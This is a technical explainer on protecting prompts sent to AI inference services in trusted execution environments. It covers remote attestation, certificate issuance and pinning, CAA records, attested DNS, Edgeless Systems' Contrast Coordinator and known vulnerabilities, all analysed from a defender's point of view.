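Instead of an up-to-date list, the caller now needs only the organisation's root certificate from a trustworthy source and, preferably, its current revocation list. The paper does not cover how the certificates reach callers, but the method affects privacy. A public directory of certificates exposes the whole fleet. If each server sends its own certificate with its evidence, a caller sees only the machines it connects to, although the revocation list still indicates how many machines have left service.

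The caller now trusts the organisation's locks, staff, suppliers and signing key. The enrolment procedure does not prove that a chip is in the building. For Intel machines, it checks only the chip maker's certificate and assumes the administrator obtained it in a secure environment. An administrator who accepts a certificate from the wrong machine will enrol that machine, the mistake Edgeless Systems warns about.

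Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a statement about its PIID. An IETF draft covers these endorsements for SGX and TDX. *TEE Anchor* also works with AMD and Arm, but it is a prototype, and Sakurai leaves operational deployment to future work.

### Authorisation through a cloud provider

On SEV-SNP, AMD can certify that evidence comes from a particular cloud provider. AMD holds a secret seed for each registered provider. When a provider requests a signing key, called the VLEK, for one of its machines, AMD derives the key from that provider's seed and certifies it. The machine's firmware then signs evidence with the VLEK instead of the chip's own key.

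A client that requires the VLEK of one named provider doesn't need a list of that provider's machines, so the provider doesn't have to publish one. The client has to trust AMD to issue these keys only to the right provider, and the provider to install them only on machines it guards. The scheme is intended for cloud providers, so a hospital or bank with its own servers would need another method.

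Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines a root of trust from the chip maker with one from the data-centre operator. The guest's evidence authenticates a key in a virtual TPM on the host, and the provider certifies that TPM. The client therefore also depends on the TPM. *TEE Anchor* cites TPM-Fail, an attack on TPMs that required no physical access. It also cites DCEA's figures of about 300 milliseconds to get a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 to get one from a physical TPM.

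The Proof of Cloud Alliance avoids relying on a single provider. Its members maintain a signed registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations, and they add entries by majority vote. Anyone who can read the registry learns where an operator's machines are, and a caller has to trust the majority of members.

### Can a machine check replace connection binding?

*TEE Anchor* argues that its endorsement can also prevent relay attacks if the evidence covers the server's certificate. The paper assumes that private keys leak from a guest only through physical attacks, which a well-guarded machine prevents.

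That assumption doesn't cover keys that administrators can read in a Kubernetes Secret or keys that a server bug reveals. Sakurai treats workload bugs as outside a TEE's protection, which is normal for a hardware design, but a bug that reveals the key still exposes the caller's prompt.

Contrast had such a leak in its guest image. Intruder's *CVE-2026-145606* (2026) describes how, in versions before 1.26.2, the guest automatically activated unprotected disk partitions at startup. A malicious host could add a swap partition, put the guest under memory pressure and read the data the guest moved to disk, including secrets. The attack needed no interposer, and a list of approved chips would not have prevented it. Connection binding would have stopped the host from using a stolen certificate key in a relay, but the host could still have read any prompts in the swapped memory.

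The comparison below assumes that the attacker has already passed the server name check and that the evidence covers at least the certificate key.

| Attack | Does connection binding stop it? | Does an approved-machine check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay with a certificate key from a Secret or a software bug | Yes | No |
| Forged evidence from the attacker's own machine | No | Yes |
| Genuine guest on the attacker's machine, with its keys read from memory | No | Yes |
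| Diversion to an honest guest on an unapproved machine | No | Yes |
| Diversion to an outsider's identical guest on an approved machine | No | No |
| Interposer on an approved machine | No | No |

A client that faces both forged and relayed evidence needs both connection binding and a machine check. An attacker who can forge evidence can bind it to their own connection, so connection binding doesn't stop them. A relay forwards genuine evidence from the expected machine, so it passes the machine check.

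Provider-wide approval still leaves room for diversion, since anyone can rent a guest from a large cloud provider.

An interposer on an approved machine is harder to rule out. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, supply-chain tampering and legally compelled access as ways to install one. A provider's staff may already control the host software, so they would need only a brief visit to the server to install the interposer. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines from its threat model. If a customer uses confidential computing because it does not trust the cloud provider, the provider's endorsement does not protect the customer from that provider.

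## How can a confidential pod hold a certificate that ordinary clients accept?

Binding values and lists of approved chips help only clients that can read attestation evidence, and browsers and standard HTTP libraries can't. They reject the self-signed certificates that RA-TLS uses, and they ignore evidence in any optional certificate field they don't recognise. To serve them, a pod needs a certificate from a public certification authority that they already trust. Most public authorities refuse to sign certificates with custom extensions, according to *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*, a post on Flashbots' forum, so the evidence usually has to reach clients some other way.

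A public authority never needs the private key, and the applicant that proves control of the domain can be a program inside the guest.

### A certificate for a key made in the guest

Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) is the protocol through which Let's Encrypt and other authorities issue certificates without human involvement. It accounts for most web certificates, as Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025) note in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*. The guest behind inference.example could use it like this:

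1. The guest generates a certificate key and a separate ACME account key, which signs its messages to the authority. It registers an account.
2. It orders a certificate for inference.example. The authority replies with a challenge containing a random token.
3. The guest joins the token to a hash of its public account key. For an HTTP-01 challenge, it serves the result on port 80 of inference.example. For a DNS-01 challenge, it publishes a hash of the result in a DNS text record:

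`_acme-challenge.inference.example TXT SHA-256(token || "." || hash of public account key)`

4. The authority fetches the file or record and compares it with the value it expects. It also reads the domain's CAA records, which limit who may issue certificates for the name.
5. The guest sends a certificate signing request (CSR) containing the public certificate key and the domain name. It signs the request with the private certificate key, which proves that it holds that key.
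6. The authority submits the certificate to public logs and returns a signed copy.

Only the public key leaves the guest, provided that the measured software has no function for exporting the private one.

The HTTP-01 and DNS-01 challenges require trust in different people. HTTP-01 needs port 80 traffic to reach the guest, and a cluster administrator who controls that route could answer a challenge for their own key. DNS-01 needs the guest to have permission to edit the domain's records, and whoever grants that permission can usually edit them too.

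Tinfoil, which sells AI inference in TEEs, uses ACME in this way. At boot, each guest generates one key pair for TLS and another for encrypting request bodies, and obtains evidence covering both public keys. It then requests a certificate for a name under tinfoil.sh. Tinfoil puts a hash of the attestation report in the certificate's list of domain names, a field that public certificate authorities already sign. An outsider can run Tinfoil's open-source code in a genuine TEE and get valid evidence, but can't get a certificate for a tinfoil.sh name without controlling the domain.

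The disadvantage is that the pod depends on an outside company at boot. If the account key or certificate key exists only in the guest's memory, each restart requires a new certificate. A DNS delay, a rate limit or an outage at the authority can keep the pod offline. The Flashbots post gives the example of a service that has to restart every instance at once to install a fix.

### A key delivered after attestation

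Alternatively, the operator can obtain a certificate as usual and give the private key to a key broker such as Trustee's, which releases it to each guest that passes attestation. The guest doesn't have to wait for a certificate authority, and all replicas can present the same certificate.

The broker can check who receives the private key, but not whether someone kept a copy. In the design that Morphisms documents, for example, the customer generates a wildcard certificate, which covers all direct subdomains of a name, and stores its private key on their own machine before provisioning it.

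The broker also has to tell workloads apart. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a version of Kubernetes whose evidence covers a whole cluster machine. Two pods on one machine produce the same launch measurements even if they run different containers, so a broker that relied on those measurements alone would let any pod on that machine image fetch any other pod's secrets. Confidential AI therefore had to create a separate identity for each workload. The article discusses model weights, but a TLS key would need the same protection.

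dstack, the confidential-container platform from Phala, has a third option. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe a key-management service that runs in TEEs and derives each application's secrets from a root key and a hash of the application's code and configuration. dstack's gateway generates its certificate from such secrets. No person needs to handle the key, and it can survive a restart. But in the simpler version of the service, every node has the whole root key, so one compromised node exposes it. Another version splits the root key so that an attacker has to compromise a set number of nodes. Phala's user documentation instead describes a key pair that the guest generates itself.

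| | Key made in the guest | Key from a TEE key service | Key delivered by a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else can hold it | Nobody, if the measured code never exports it | The key service and other instances of the application | The operator, the broker and anyone who copied it earlier |
| How replicas get it | Each makes its own key, or they share one over an attested channel | Each receives the same derived key | Each receives the same key |
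| What a client can infer from evidence naming the key | The connection's other end holds a key that exists only in that guest | The other end is an approved instance, or someone who compromised the key service | The guest holds the key, but the other end may be someone else with a copy |
| What a browser can infer | Someone who controlled the domain obtained the certificate | The same | The same |

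Flashbots leaves the public certificate's key with the domain owner, and says the certificate then gives essentially the same protection as ordinary HTTPS. Clients that want stronger protection open a second TLS session inside the first, using a key made in the guest and an attested certificate. Browsers can use only the outer session. In Flashbots' tests, the inner handshake added about 0.35 milliseconds to the outer handshake's 0.6, and throughput fell by 15% on a 512-kilobyte transfer.

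### A second valid certificate

Suppose the guest behind inference.example made its own key and never exported it. An employee who can edit the company's DNS records could still read a customer's prompts:

1. The employee generates a key pair on an ordinary computer and opens an ACME account.
2. They order a certificate for inference.example and publish the text record that the authority asks for.
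3. The authority issues the certificate. The guest's own certificate also remains valid.
4. The employee changes the domain's address record to point to their computer, which decrypts each prompt and forwards it to the real service.

The browser shows the right address and no warning. The certificate authority made no mistake, because the employee controlled the domain. Lit Protocol, whose software development kit connects to services in TEEs, warns that a publicly valid certificate does not prove that its private key is in a TEE.

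A client that has checked the service's evidence once can't then rely on the domain name alone. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS*, another Flashbots forum post, points out that one domain can have several certificates, so the client must check that each later connection uses the attested key.

### Restricting who can obtain a certificate

A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record names the authorities that may issue for a domain. Landau (2019), in *Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) Record Extensions for Account URI*, the standard known as RFC 8657, adds two restrictions. `accounturi` limits issuance to one account, and `validationmethods` limits the challenges that the authority may use. The company could publish:

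`inference.example. CAA 0 issue "letsencrypt.org; accounturi=https://acme-v02.api.letsencrypt.org/acme/acct/1234; validationmethods=dns-01"`

If account 1234's key exists only in the guest, Let's Encrypt should refuse an order from any other account, even one that can answer the challenge. This stops a cluster administrator who can intercept port 80 but can't edit DNS. The company must not also publish a record without `accounturi`, because that would authorise every account at the authority it names.

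The CAA record doesn't stop the employee, who can replace it before ordering a certificate. It stops only someone who can answer a challenge but can't change the record, although Phala's *Network Privacy Through Hardware* claims that such a record keeps others from getting valid certificates "even with domain control". The authority itself applies CAA, and Landau warns that a domain remains exposed to any authority that ignores the records. This contradicts Phala's claim that a compromised authority could not issue a certificate without the TEE.

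If a guest loses its account key when it restarts, it has to open a new account, and someone then has to update the CAA record. dstack's component for custom domains, dstack-ingress, publishes the record itself, so it needs permission to edit the domain's DNS. Whoever grants that permission can probably edit the DNS too.

The restrictions also depend on the named authority recognising them. In May 2026, members of the CA/Browser Forum approved *Ballot SC098v2* (2026), which requires public authorities to process both parameters from 15 March 2027. Certificate issuers voted 22 to 1 in favour, and Apple, Google and Mozilla supported it. Let's Encrypt already enforces the account restriction. A user in the forum thread *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* ordered a certificate using an account that the domain's record did not name, and Let's Encrypt rejected the order. The ballot also lets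 authorities recognise a parent account that covers several ACME accounts, so replicas could keep separate account keys under one record.

An attacker who can forge DNS answers might hide the record from the authority. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, prevents this if the domain uses it and the authority checks the signatures. Authorities have had to check them since March 2026, according to *DNSSEC Validation for SSL Certificates*, a page by the vendor Certera. DNSSEC would not stop the employee's change, which would carry a valid signature because it comes through the domain's own DNS service.

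The service's name affects what a CAA record can restrict. If the service moved to api.inference.example, a CAA record at that name alone would not restrict a wildcard certificate for *.inference.example. Authorities check wildcard requests against the parent name, inference.example, and browsers would accept the resulting certificate at api.inference.example. A company that delegates a subdomain to someone else also can't restrict issuance there, because the delegate can publish its own CAA records.

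A CAA record has no effect on certificates that already exist. Phala tells its users to search for certificates issued before the record was created and make sure they have expired, since anyone holding the key to an unexpired one could still intercept traffic. The company can also ask the certificate authority to revoke them.

### Putting the DNS server in a TEE

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, address the employee's access directly. In their design, attested DNS (aDNS), the domain's own DNS server runs in a group of TEEs and handles certificates as follows:

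1. A guest sends aDNS evidence that covers its name, address and public keys.
2. aDNS compares the evidence with the policy for that name. If it passes, aDNS publishes the guest's address, key and evidence as DNS records.
3. The guest sends a CSR. aDNS checks that the key in it is one that the evidence covers.
4. aDNS orders the certificate from the authority and answers the DNS-01 challenge. The ACME account key never leaves the TEEs that run aDNS.
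5. aDNS logs the certificate and passes it to the guest.

The employee can no longer insert a text record under the challenge label, because aDNS reserves that label for its own certificate orders. Policies and records go into a public append-only log, so a change that weakens the policy remains visible.

A browser needs no new software to benefit, but it has to trust more parties than a client that checks evidence. It relies on aDNS, the certification authority, and the operator of the parent zone, who could assign the domain to a different DNS server. An authority might also issue a certificate after a weaker check, such as a message to the service owner's email address. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues concede that they can't prevent such rogue certificates, although public logs make it possible to find them and identify the authority responsible.

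They also built a browser extension that retrieves the evidence through DNS and checks the server's TLS key against it. With the extension, the browser doesn't have to trust the certification authority, and the extra delay was negligible.

### Finding the certificate afterwards

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. The major browsers reject a public certificate that lacks proof of submission to these logs, so the employee's certificate would have to appear there to work in a browser. Most HTTP libraries don't require this proof, so an agent's client built on one could accept a certificate that no log contains.

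Someone still has to recognise the bad entry, which is difficult because both certificates name inference.example, both may come from Let's Encrypt, and neither identifies the ACME account that ordered it. A monitor that only looks for an unexpected certificate authority would miss the employee's certificate.

Phala's gateway publishes its ACME account and the public keys of its current and past certificates, with Intel TDX evidence for those keys. An auditor can search the logs for the domain's certificates and check for keys that aren't on the list. Tinfoil's certificates contain a hash of the attestation report, so an auditor who has the report can check it against the certificate. Tinfoil provides no supported tool for querying the records and reconstructing the verification, and it directs customers who need real-time guarantees to its SDK.

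Even a vigilant monitor can detect a certificate only after the authority has issued it. The employee can read prompts until someone notices, revokes the certificate and corrects the DNS records, and a client that doesn't check revocation may accept the certificate until it expires. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prevent every attack on DNS, but say that client verification quickly detects and rejects unauthorised changes. Their claim applies to a client with attestation code, whereas a browser would load the page.

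### Evidence beside the service

The guest can publish its evidence at an ordinary web address, where a client can fetch it without a special certificate format. For a custom domain, dstack-ingress publishes four files, which Phala's *Zero Trust HTTPS* lists:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `cert.pem` | The current certificate |
| `acme-account.json` | The ACME account that requested it |
| `sha256sum.txt` | SHA-256 hashes of those two files |
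| `quote.json` | TDX evidence whose report data contains the SHA-256 hash of `sha256sum.txt` |

A caller follows the hashes from the hardware's signature to the certificate, then compares that certificate with the one the server presents. This comparison is essential because the employee can copy all four files to the ordinary computer, where their hashes and signature will still be correct and only the certificate on the connection will differ.

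The caller also has to make that comparison on the connection that will carry the prompt. Phala's instructions use command-line tools, so a user who follows them and then opens the site in a browser checks one connection and sends the prompt over another. The employee could leave the first connection alone and redirect the second.

Phala says a successful check proves that only this TEE instance has the private key. As with RA-TLS, whether this is true also depends on what the guest's software does with the key, so Phala's guide recommends checking the application's configuration hash against the published source code.

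### Pinning the attested key

Pinning means that a client accepts only a particular key or certificate for a service, even if certificate authorities have signed others. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes how the company's SDK automates this. The SDK appraises the guest's evidence, opens a TLS connection and compares the server's public key with the attested one. It sends no data if the keys differ.

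This prevents the second-certificate attack, because the employee doesn't have the guest's private key and any other key fails the comparison. Someone who has copied the guest's key can still relay connections. Browsers don't let a web page pin a TLS key, so Tinfoil encrypts request bodies separately for browser clients.

Shorter lifetimes for public certificates are making it impractical to pin a whole certificate. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. At 47 days, a service that runs all year needs at least eight certificates, and each renewal would break the pin. Lit Protocol's SDK pins the public key instead, because the certificate can change while the virtual machine keeps running.

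A key pin keeps working after certificate renewal only if the guest keeps the same key. Tinfoil's guests generate new keys at every boot, and replicas may each have their own, so a fixed list of keys inside an application would soon block legitimate servers. The client can avoid this by obtaining evidence for each new key and pinning the key only after the evidence passes verification. The pin then depends on an approved software release, which usually changes less often than the keys.

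Shorter lifetimes help against leftover and fraudulent certificates. A certificate the employee obtained the day before a new CAA record took effect could last up to 200 days now, but only 47 under the 2029 limit. Shorter lifetimes also force the service to contact its authority more often, so an outage there would be noticed sooner.

### Attestation to the certification authority

The authority could appraise the guest's evidence itself before signing. *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, defines a way to include evidence in a CSR. An authority might, for example, require proof that the private key is inside a hardware security module and cannot be exported. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes how the applicant obtains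 a nonce for the evidence.

For a confidential pod, the authority would have to appraise the evidence as an RA-TLS client does, checking the report data against the key in the CSR.

A separate draft, *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* by Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues (2026), adds a challenge that validates a device's identity through attestation. Cocker (2026), who reviewed an earlier version for the IETF, notes that the device answers with an attestation statement in the format of WebAuthn, a standard for logging in to websites. The challenge suits an organisation that issues certificates to its own equipment, but knowing which device made a request doesn't establish which containers a guest is running.

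An attesting authority could let an ordinary TLS client benefit from attestation without reading evidence, but the client would have to trust the authority's reference values and appraisal. *Gaps in Attested TLS Protocols for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) lists this reliance as a limitation, along with the lack of fresh evidence for each connection. The authority checks the guest only once, when it issues the certificate. Gu and colleagues likewise group an attested CSR with designs that tie evidence to a reusable key.

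The employee could also order a certificate from an authority that doesn't ask for evidence. A CAA record could exclude such authorities, but with the same weakness as before. Zhou and colleagues say their CAA records authorise issuers that verify TEE attestation, but the record in Phala's documentation names Let's Encrypt, which checks control of the domain. If an authority served both attested and ordinary applicants, it would need to mark the attested certificates, and browsers would ignore the mark.

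## How can one attested authority vouch for many pods?

A service can run its own certificate authority inside a TEE. The authority attests each pod once and issues it a certificate. Callers check the certificate instead of the pod's evidence. This is most useful for a service with many replicas, where producing evidence for every connection is slow.

### The cost of fresh evidence behind a load balancer

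Flashbots used to put evidence in certificates, then switched to generating evidence for each TLS connection, covering a value exported from that connection. In June 2026, *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* explained why Flashbots was switching back. On Google Cloud, a TDX guest took about 39 milliseconds to produce evidence, and two simultaneous requests took almost twice as long as one. A single quoting enclave signs for every TDX guest on a host, so guests also have to wait for each other. At 39 milliseconds per connection, a host could support about 25 new attested connections a second. Checking the evidence took only about 0.5 milliseconds once the client had cached Intel's supporting data.

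*Proof of Cloud* (2025) measured a similar 50 milliseconds on Google Cloud but about 1.1 seconds on a bare-metal TDX machine, and attributed the gap to host configuration. AMD guests are faster, but their requests also queue. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), each SEV-SNP report took about 4.4 milliseconds, and the last of ten simultaneous requests took about 44 milliseconds.

The queue became a problem for Flashbots in a marketplace where traders send large amounts of transaction data to several guests over many connections. A client could skip attestation for guests it had already checked, but a load balancer chooses which guest the client reaches. The client would therefore have to attest the whole fleet in advance, with no way to address a particular guest.

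Flashbots solves this with the nested TLS sessions described earlier. The client checks the inner certificate of whichever replica it reaches, and can cache the result. The evidence covers the certificate's validity period as well as its public key, so someone who steals the inner key can't reuse the evidence in a certificate with later dates, as they could with COCOON's evidence. Replicas can share a long-lived public certificate for the outer session instead of ordering one at boot, which took about 7 seconds with Let's Encrypt when Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues measured it. The second layer of encryption added about 6% to the time per byte.

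In return, the client gives up the freshness that a nonce would provide, as it does with RA-TLS. In November 2025, *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* proposed filling half the report data with a hash of the certificate key and half with an exported value, so each client could choose which to check. This design would still require new evidence for every connection.

Under the redesign, every client also needs reference values and code to appraise each replica's evidence. An attested authority can appraise the evidence for all the clients.

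### Contrast's manifest and Coordinator

In Edgeless Systems' Contrast, the Coordinator is both the verifier for the pods and their certificate authority. Contrast follows the passport model, with a certificate as the attestation result. *C8s* (2026) describes another Kubernetes design with an attested issuer of this kind.

The Coordinator enforces a manifest, a JSON file that Contrast's command-line tool generates from the deployment's Kubernetes files. According to Edgeless Systems, the manifest has an entry for each permitted kind of pod, with the hash of the pod's initialisation data and the names to put in its certificate. The manifest also contains reference values for the guest image and hardware platform, and identifies the keys that can authorise updates or recovery. Replicas with the same configuration match the same entry, so the operator can add more without changing the manifest.

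For inference.example, the process would run as follows:

1. The company appraises the Coordinator with the command-line tool and uploads the manifest. The Coordinator generates its keys.
2. A pod starts. Its guest hashes the initialisation data and stops if the hash differs from the one in the hardware evidence.
3. A small program called the Initializer contacts the Coordinator and sends it the pod's evidence during the TLS handshake.
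4. The Coordinator compares the evidence with the manifest and issues the pod a certificate if it matches. Otherwise the pod remains in its initialisation phase and the model server doesn't start.
5. A customer generates the expected manifest from the company's deployment files and runs `contrast verify`. The command appraises the Coordinator and checks that its active manifest is identical to the customer's.
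6. The command saves two of the Coordinator's certificates, called the root CA and mesh CA certificates. The customer configures the agent's client to trust one of them, and the client can then check any replica's certificate without seeing its evidence.

Step 5 requires the most judgement. Edgeless Systems' *Deployment verification* tells customers to review the pod definitions and at least confirm that the images are expected releases. It strongly advises against auditing a finished manifest by reading it, because a reader can easily miss small differences in the generated policies. The tool must also be authentic. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* calls it the effective root of trust because it contains the reference values for the Coordinator.

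### Where the keys are

The Coordinator generates a random secret seed when it receives its first manifest. It uses this seed to derive the root key and a key for signing the manifest history, according to Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*. It returns an encrypted copy of the seed to the seed share owner, the person who can later recover the Coordinator.

| Key or secret | Where it is | What its holder can do |
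|---|---|---|
| Pod's certificate key | In the pod's guest | Act as that pod in TLS handshakes |
| Mesh CA key | In the Coordinator and any attested replicas of it | Sign pod certificates under the current manifest |
| Root key | In the Coordinator, which derives it from the seed | Sign the intermediate certificate that links pods to the root |
| Secret seed | In the Coordinator, with an encrypted copy outside | Derive the root key, the history key and the pods' storage secrets |
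| Seed share owner's key | With the person responsible for recovery | Decrypt the seed and recover the Coordinator |
| Workload owner's key | With the operator, possibly in a hardware security module | Authorise a new manifest |

pkg.go.dev's *ca* (2024) documents the code that issues the certificates. The mesh CA key has two certificates, one that it signs itself and another, called the intermediate, that the root key signs. A client can therefore verify the same pod certificate in two ways:

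`mesh CA → pod`

`root CA → intermediate CA → pod`

The first chain is specific to one manifest, because the Coordinator replaces the mesh CA key at every update. The second chain still works after one.

### Three kinds of port on one pod

A program can load its certificate and key from files in the pod, or leave TLS to Contrast's service mesh. The mesh adds a sidecar, a second container in the pod that runs the Envoy proxy. Envoy decrypts incoming connections and passes them to the program, so TLS still ends inside the guest.

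By default, Envoy requires a client certificate from the mesh CA on every port. Edgeless Systems' *Configure TLS* makes exceptions for two ports with this setting:

`contrast.edgeless.systems/servicemesh-ingress: "main#8001#false##metrics#8080#true"`

Each entry gives a label, a port and whether to disable the sidecar's TLS, with `##` between entries.

| Port | Server certificate from the sidecar? | Client certificate required? | Where TLS ends |
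|---|---|---|---|
| 8001 | Yes | No | In the sidecar |
| 8080 | No | Not by the sidecar | In the program, if it uses TLS at all |
| Any other | Yes | Yes, from the mesh CA | In the sidecar |

The agent calling inference.example is outside the mesh and has no such certificate, so the company would accept prompts on a port like 8001 and identify customers another way, such as by API key. Ports that serve only the company's other confidential pods can keep the default, which lets Envoy reject any client the Coordinator has not approved.

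In the example, port 8080 serves metrics in plain text. The same setting is safe for prompts if the program handles TLS itself, perhaps with a public certificate for a key made in the guest. If it doesn't, cluster administrators can read the prompts on the network. A customer can tell which case applies by reviewing the deployment files.

Administrators can't change a port's treatment by editing the setting on a running pod. Edgeless Systems' *Service mesh* explains that the command-line tool copies the setting into an environment variable for the sidecar, after which the runtime ignores the original. The pod's policy restricts environment variables, so a pod with a different value would no longer match the manifest. Contrast doesn't enforce the order in which containers start, so the guest blocks all incoming connections until the sidecar is ready.

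For outgoing traffic, the program connects to a local address, such as 127.0.0.2:4001. Envoy forwards the connection to the real service over TLS, presents the pod's certificate and requires the service to present one issued by the mesh CA.

### Trusting the root or the mesh CA

Suppose the company updates its manifest to allow a new image that stores prompts. The Coordinator will attest pods running that image and give them certificates. A client that trusts the root will accept these pods without warning, because their certificates still chain to that root. A client that trusts only the old mesh CA certificate will refuse them until the customer reviews the new manifest. Edgeless Systems therefore recommends the root only to customers who fully trust all future manifests, and the mesh CA to those who don't trust the operator.

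Customers who choose the mesh CA have to verify the Coordinator again more often. An update or a manual recovery after a restart changes the mesh CA, even if the manifest stays the same. An agent's client can't tell from the failed connection whether the software has changed, so it has to verify the Coordinator again and compare manifests. Running at least three Coordinator replicas avoids some of these interruptions. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* describes how a restarted replica attests to a working one and receives the seed and the mesh CA key from it.

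The operator can prevent manifest updates by omitting the workload owner's key from the manifest. The client can then rely on the root without worrying about a new manifest, but the operator must deploy a new Coordinator to install a security fix.

A pod attests when it starts, but its certificate is valid for a year and the Coordinator's certificates for ten. Edgeless Systems chose these periods to exceed the expected life of a pod. Someone who steals a pod's key after attestation can impersonate the pod until the client stops accepting its certificate.

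Uploading the manifest again replaces the certificates sooner, though running pods keep their old ones until the operator restarts them. Until then, pods with old certificates and pods with new ones reject connections from each other. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* presents this as protection for updated pods against older ones that an attacker may have compromised. It doesn't protect a client that trusts the root, because the thief can still present the old pod certificate with the old intermediate certificate, and both chain to the root until they expire.

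By default, each pod certificate contains the pod's name and the wildcard `*`, which stands for any hostname. The wildcard prevents the name check from distinguishing one approved pod from another, although Edgeless Systems says it doesn't weaken security because Contrast treats DNS as untrusted anyway. If the company also runs a confidential pod for billing, an attacker could redirect the agent's connection there, and the billing pod's certificate would pass. The prompt would then reach approved software other than the model server. The company can prevent this by giving each kind of pod its own name in the manifest and removing the wildcard, if the client checks the name.

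The root also depends on a person outside the TEE. The seed share owner can decrypt the seed and derive the root key on an ordinary computer, then sign a certificate for any key. If that person works for the company, a client that trusts the root is relying on an employee whom confidential computing was supposed to exclude. Edgeless Systems says operators should consider the whole deployment compromised if the seed or its owner's key leaks. The seed does not determine the mesh CA key, so someone with the seed can't use it to forge certificates that a client would accept if it trusts only a mesh CA certificate it has already verified.

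### A genuine Coordinator with an attacker's seed

In February 2025, Edgeless Systems fixed a flaw that let an outsider choose the seed. OSV's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025) rates it 7.1 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.4.1 as vulnerable. A Coordinator in recovery didn't verify the seed it received. Against inference.example, an attacker could have used it as follows:

1. Start a genuine Coordinator in a TEE, with a manifest that would pass the customer's check.
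2. Put it through recovery with a seed of the attacker's choice.
3. Redirect the customer's verification request to this Coordinator. Its evidence is valid, its software is approved and its manifest is the expected one, so the tool saves its root certificate.
4. Derive the root key from the known seed and sign a certificate for an ordinary computer.
5. Redirect the agent to that computer. A client that trusts the saved root accepts the certificate and sends the prompt.

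The hardware correctly reported the Coordinator's code and configuration, but that code had accepted a secret from an unknown party. Binding the evidence to the customer's connection wouldn't have helped, because the customer was connected to the Coordinator that the hardware had attested.

The operator was at risk too. During a manifest update, the command-line tool did not by default compare the new root certificate with the old one. If the tool's traffic went to the false Coordinator, the attacker could recover the storage secrets of pods deployed afterwards, because a Coordinator derives those secrets from its seed.

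The flaw did not expose the legitimate Coordinator's keys or change the software in any pod. OSV also lists certificates that chain to the mesh CA as unaffected, which is consistent with the mesh CA's key not being derived from the seed. A client that trusted only the mesh CA would therefore have rejected the certificate in step 5.

As a workaround, operators could save the root certificate when they first set the manifest and compare it bit for bit after each later command. A new customer has no earlier copy, so they would have to get one from the company over a channel the attacker didn't control.

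Edgeless Systems' older product MarbleRun, which gave Contrast its two-chain certificate design, had a similar flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-w7wm-2425-7p2h* (2025) explains that MarbleRun's Coordinator checked whether a recovery key could decrypt the saved state, but not whether the key came from someone the manifest authorised. An attacker could therefore make up a saved state and encrypt it under their own recovery keys.

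In current versions of Contrast, the Coordinator authenticates the seed share owner before accepting the seed. That closes this route, but a false Coordinator is still more dangerous than a false pod because it can certify any number of false pods. Contrast's list of approved chips, which Edgeless Systems recommends as a defense against relay attacks, is therefore particularly important for the Coordinator.

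### Pods that vouch for one another

A 2026 poster from Aalto University removes the central issuer. Niskanen, Ngo and Gunn, in *Beyond the Pod*, want to prove that a whole application is correct, including which components it has and how they fit together, without trusting the Kubernetes control plane. Their protocol has two phases:

1. A sidecar in each pod creates its own local certificate authority and sends the new CA certificate to the other pods. Together, the pods assemble a manifest that assigns each role in the application to one of these certificates.
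2. Each pod obtains hardware evidence containing a hash of the complete manifest. The sidecars collect the evidence from all the pods.

The order matters because a pod can't include the other pods' certificates in its evidence until those certificates exist. The list of peers may come from the untrusted control plane. If an administrator adds a false pod to it, that pod has to produce acceptable evidence too. If the administrator gives pods different lists, the hashes in their evidence won't match.

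As in Contrast, Envoy handles the pods' traffic and requires certificates from both ends. It starts only after receiving the pod's certificate and the approved CA certificates of its peers. An outside client downloads the manifest and all the evidence, compares them with its own reference values and expected topology, and pins the CA certificate it needs for TLS.

No single key in this design can certify the entire application. An attacker who steals one pod's CA key can impersonate only that pod, as long as every client checks which role each CA belongs to. Stealing Contrast's mesh CA key would let the attacker impersonate any pod. The Aalto evidence also identifies the particular instances that make up the application, whereas Contrast's manifest specifies which kinds of pod may join but not which instances are running.

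Under the Aalto design, a client of a 100-pod application has to appraise 100 pieces of evidence, while Contrast's customer appraises only one Coordinator. At the 0.5 milliseconds per piece that Flashbots measured for TDX, this would take about 50 milliseconds plus download time, which is acceptable if the client does it rarely.

Frequent changes are harder to accommodate. A new replica has a new CA certificate, which changes the manifest, so evidence from the existing pods no longer covers the whole application. Repeating the protocol would require new evidence from every pod and a new check by every client. Niskanen and colleagues list scaling, restarts, short-lived pods and persistent storage as open questions. Contrast's Coordinator can admit another replica of the inference.example model server without affecting the other pods or their callers, so it is better suited to a service that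 adds and removes replicas with demand.

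## What happens when a load balancer decrypts traffic outside the TEE?

A service that adds and removes replicas needs a load balancer in front of them, and load balancers usually decrypt the traffic they forward. If the company behind inference.example uses one that does, the agent's TLS connection ends at the load balancer, which picks a confidential pod and forwards the request over a second connection.

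The company can attest the second connection, from the load balancer to the pod, by having the load balancer check each pod's evidence as an RA-TLS client would. These checks protect the prompt only after it leaves the load balancer, where someone may already have copied it.

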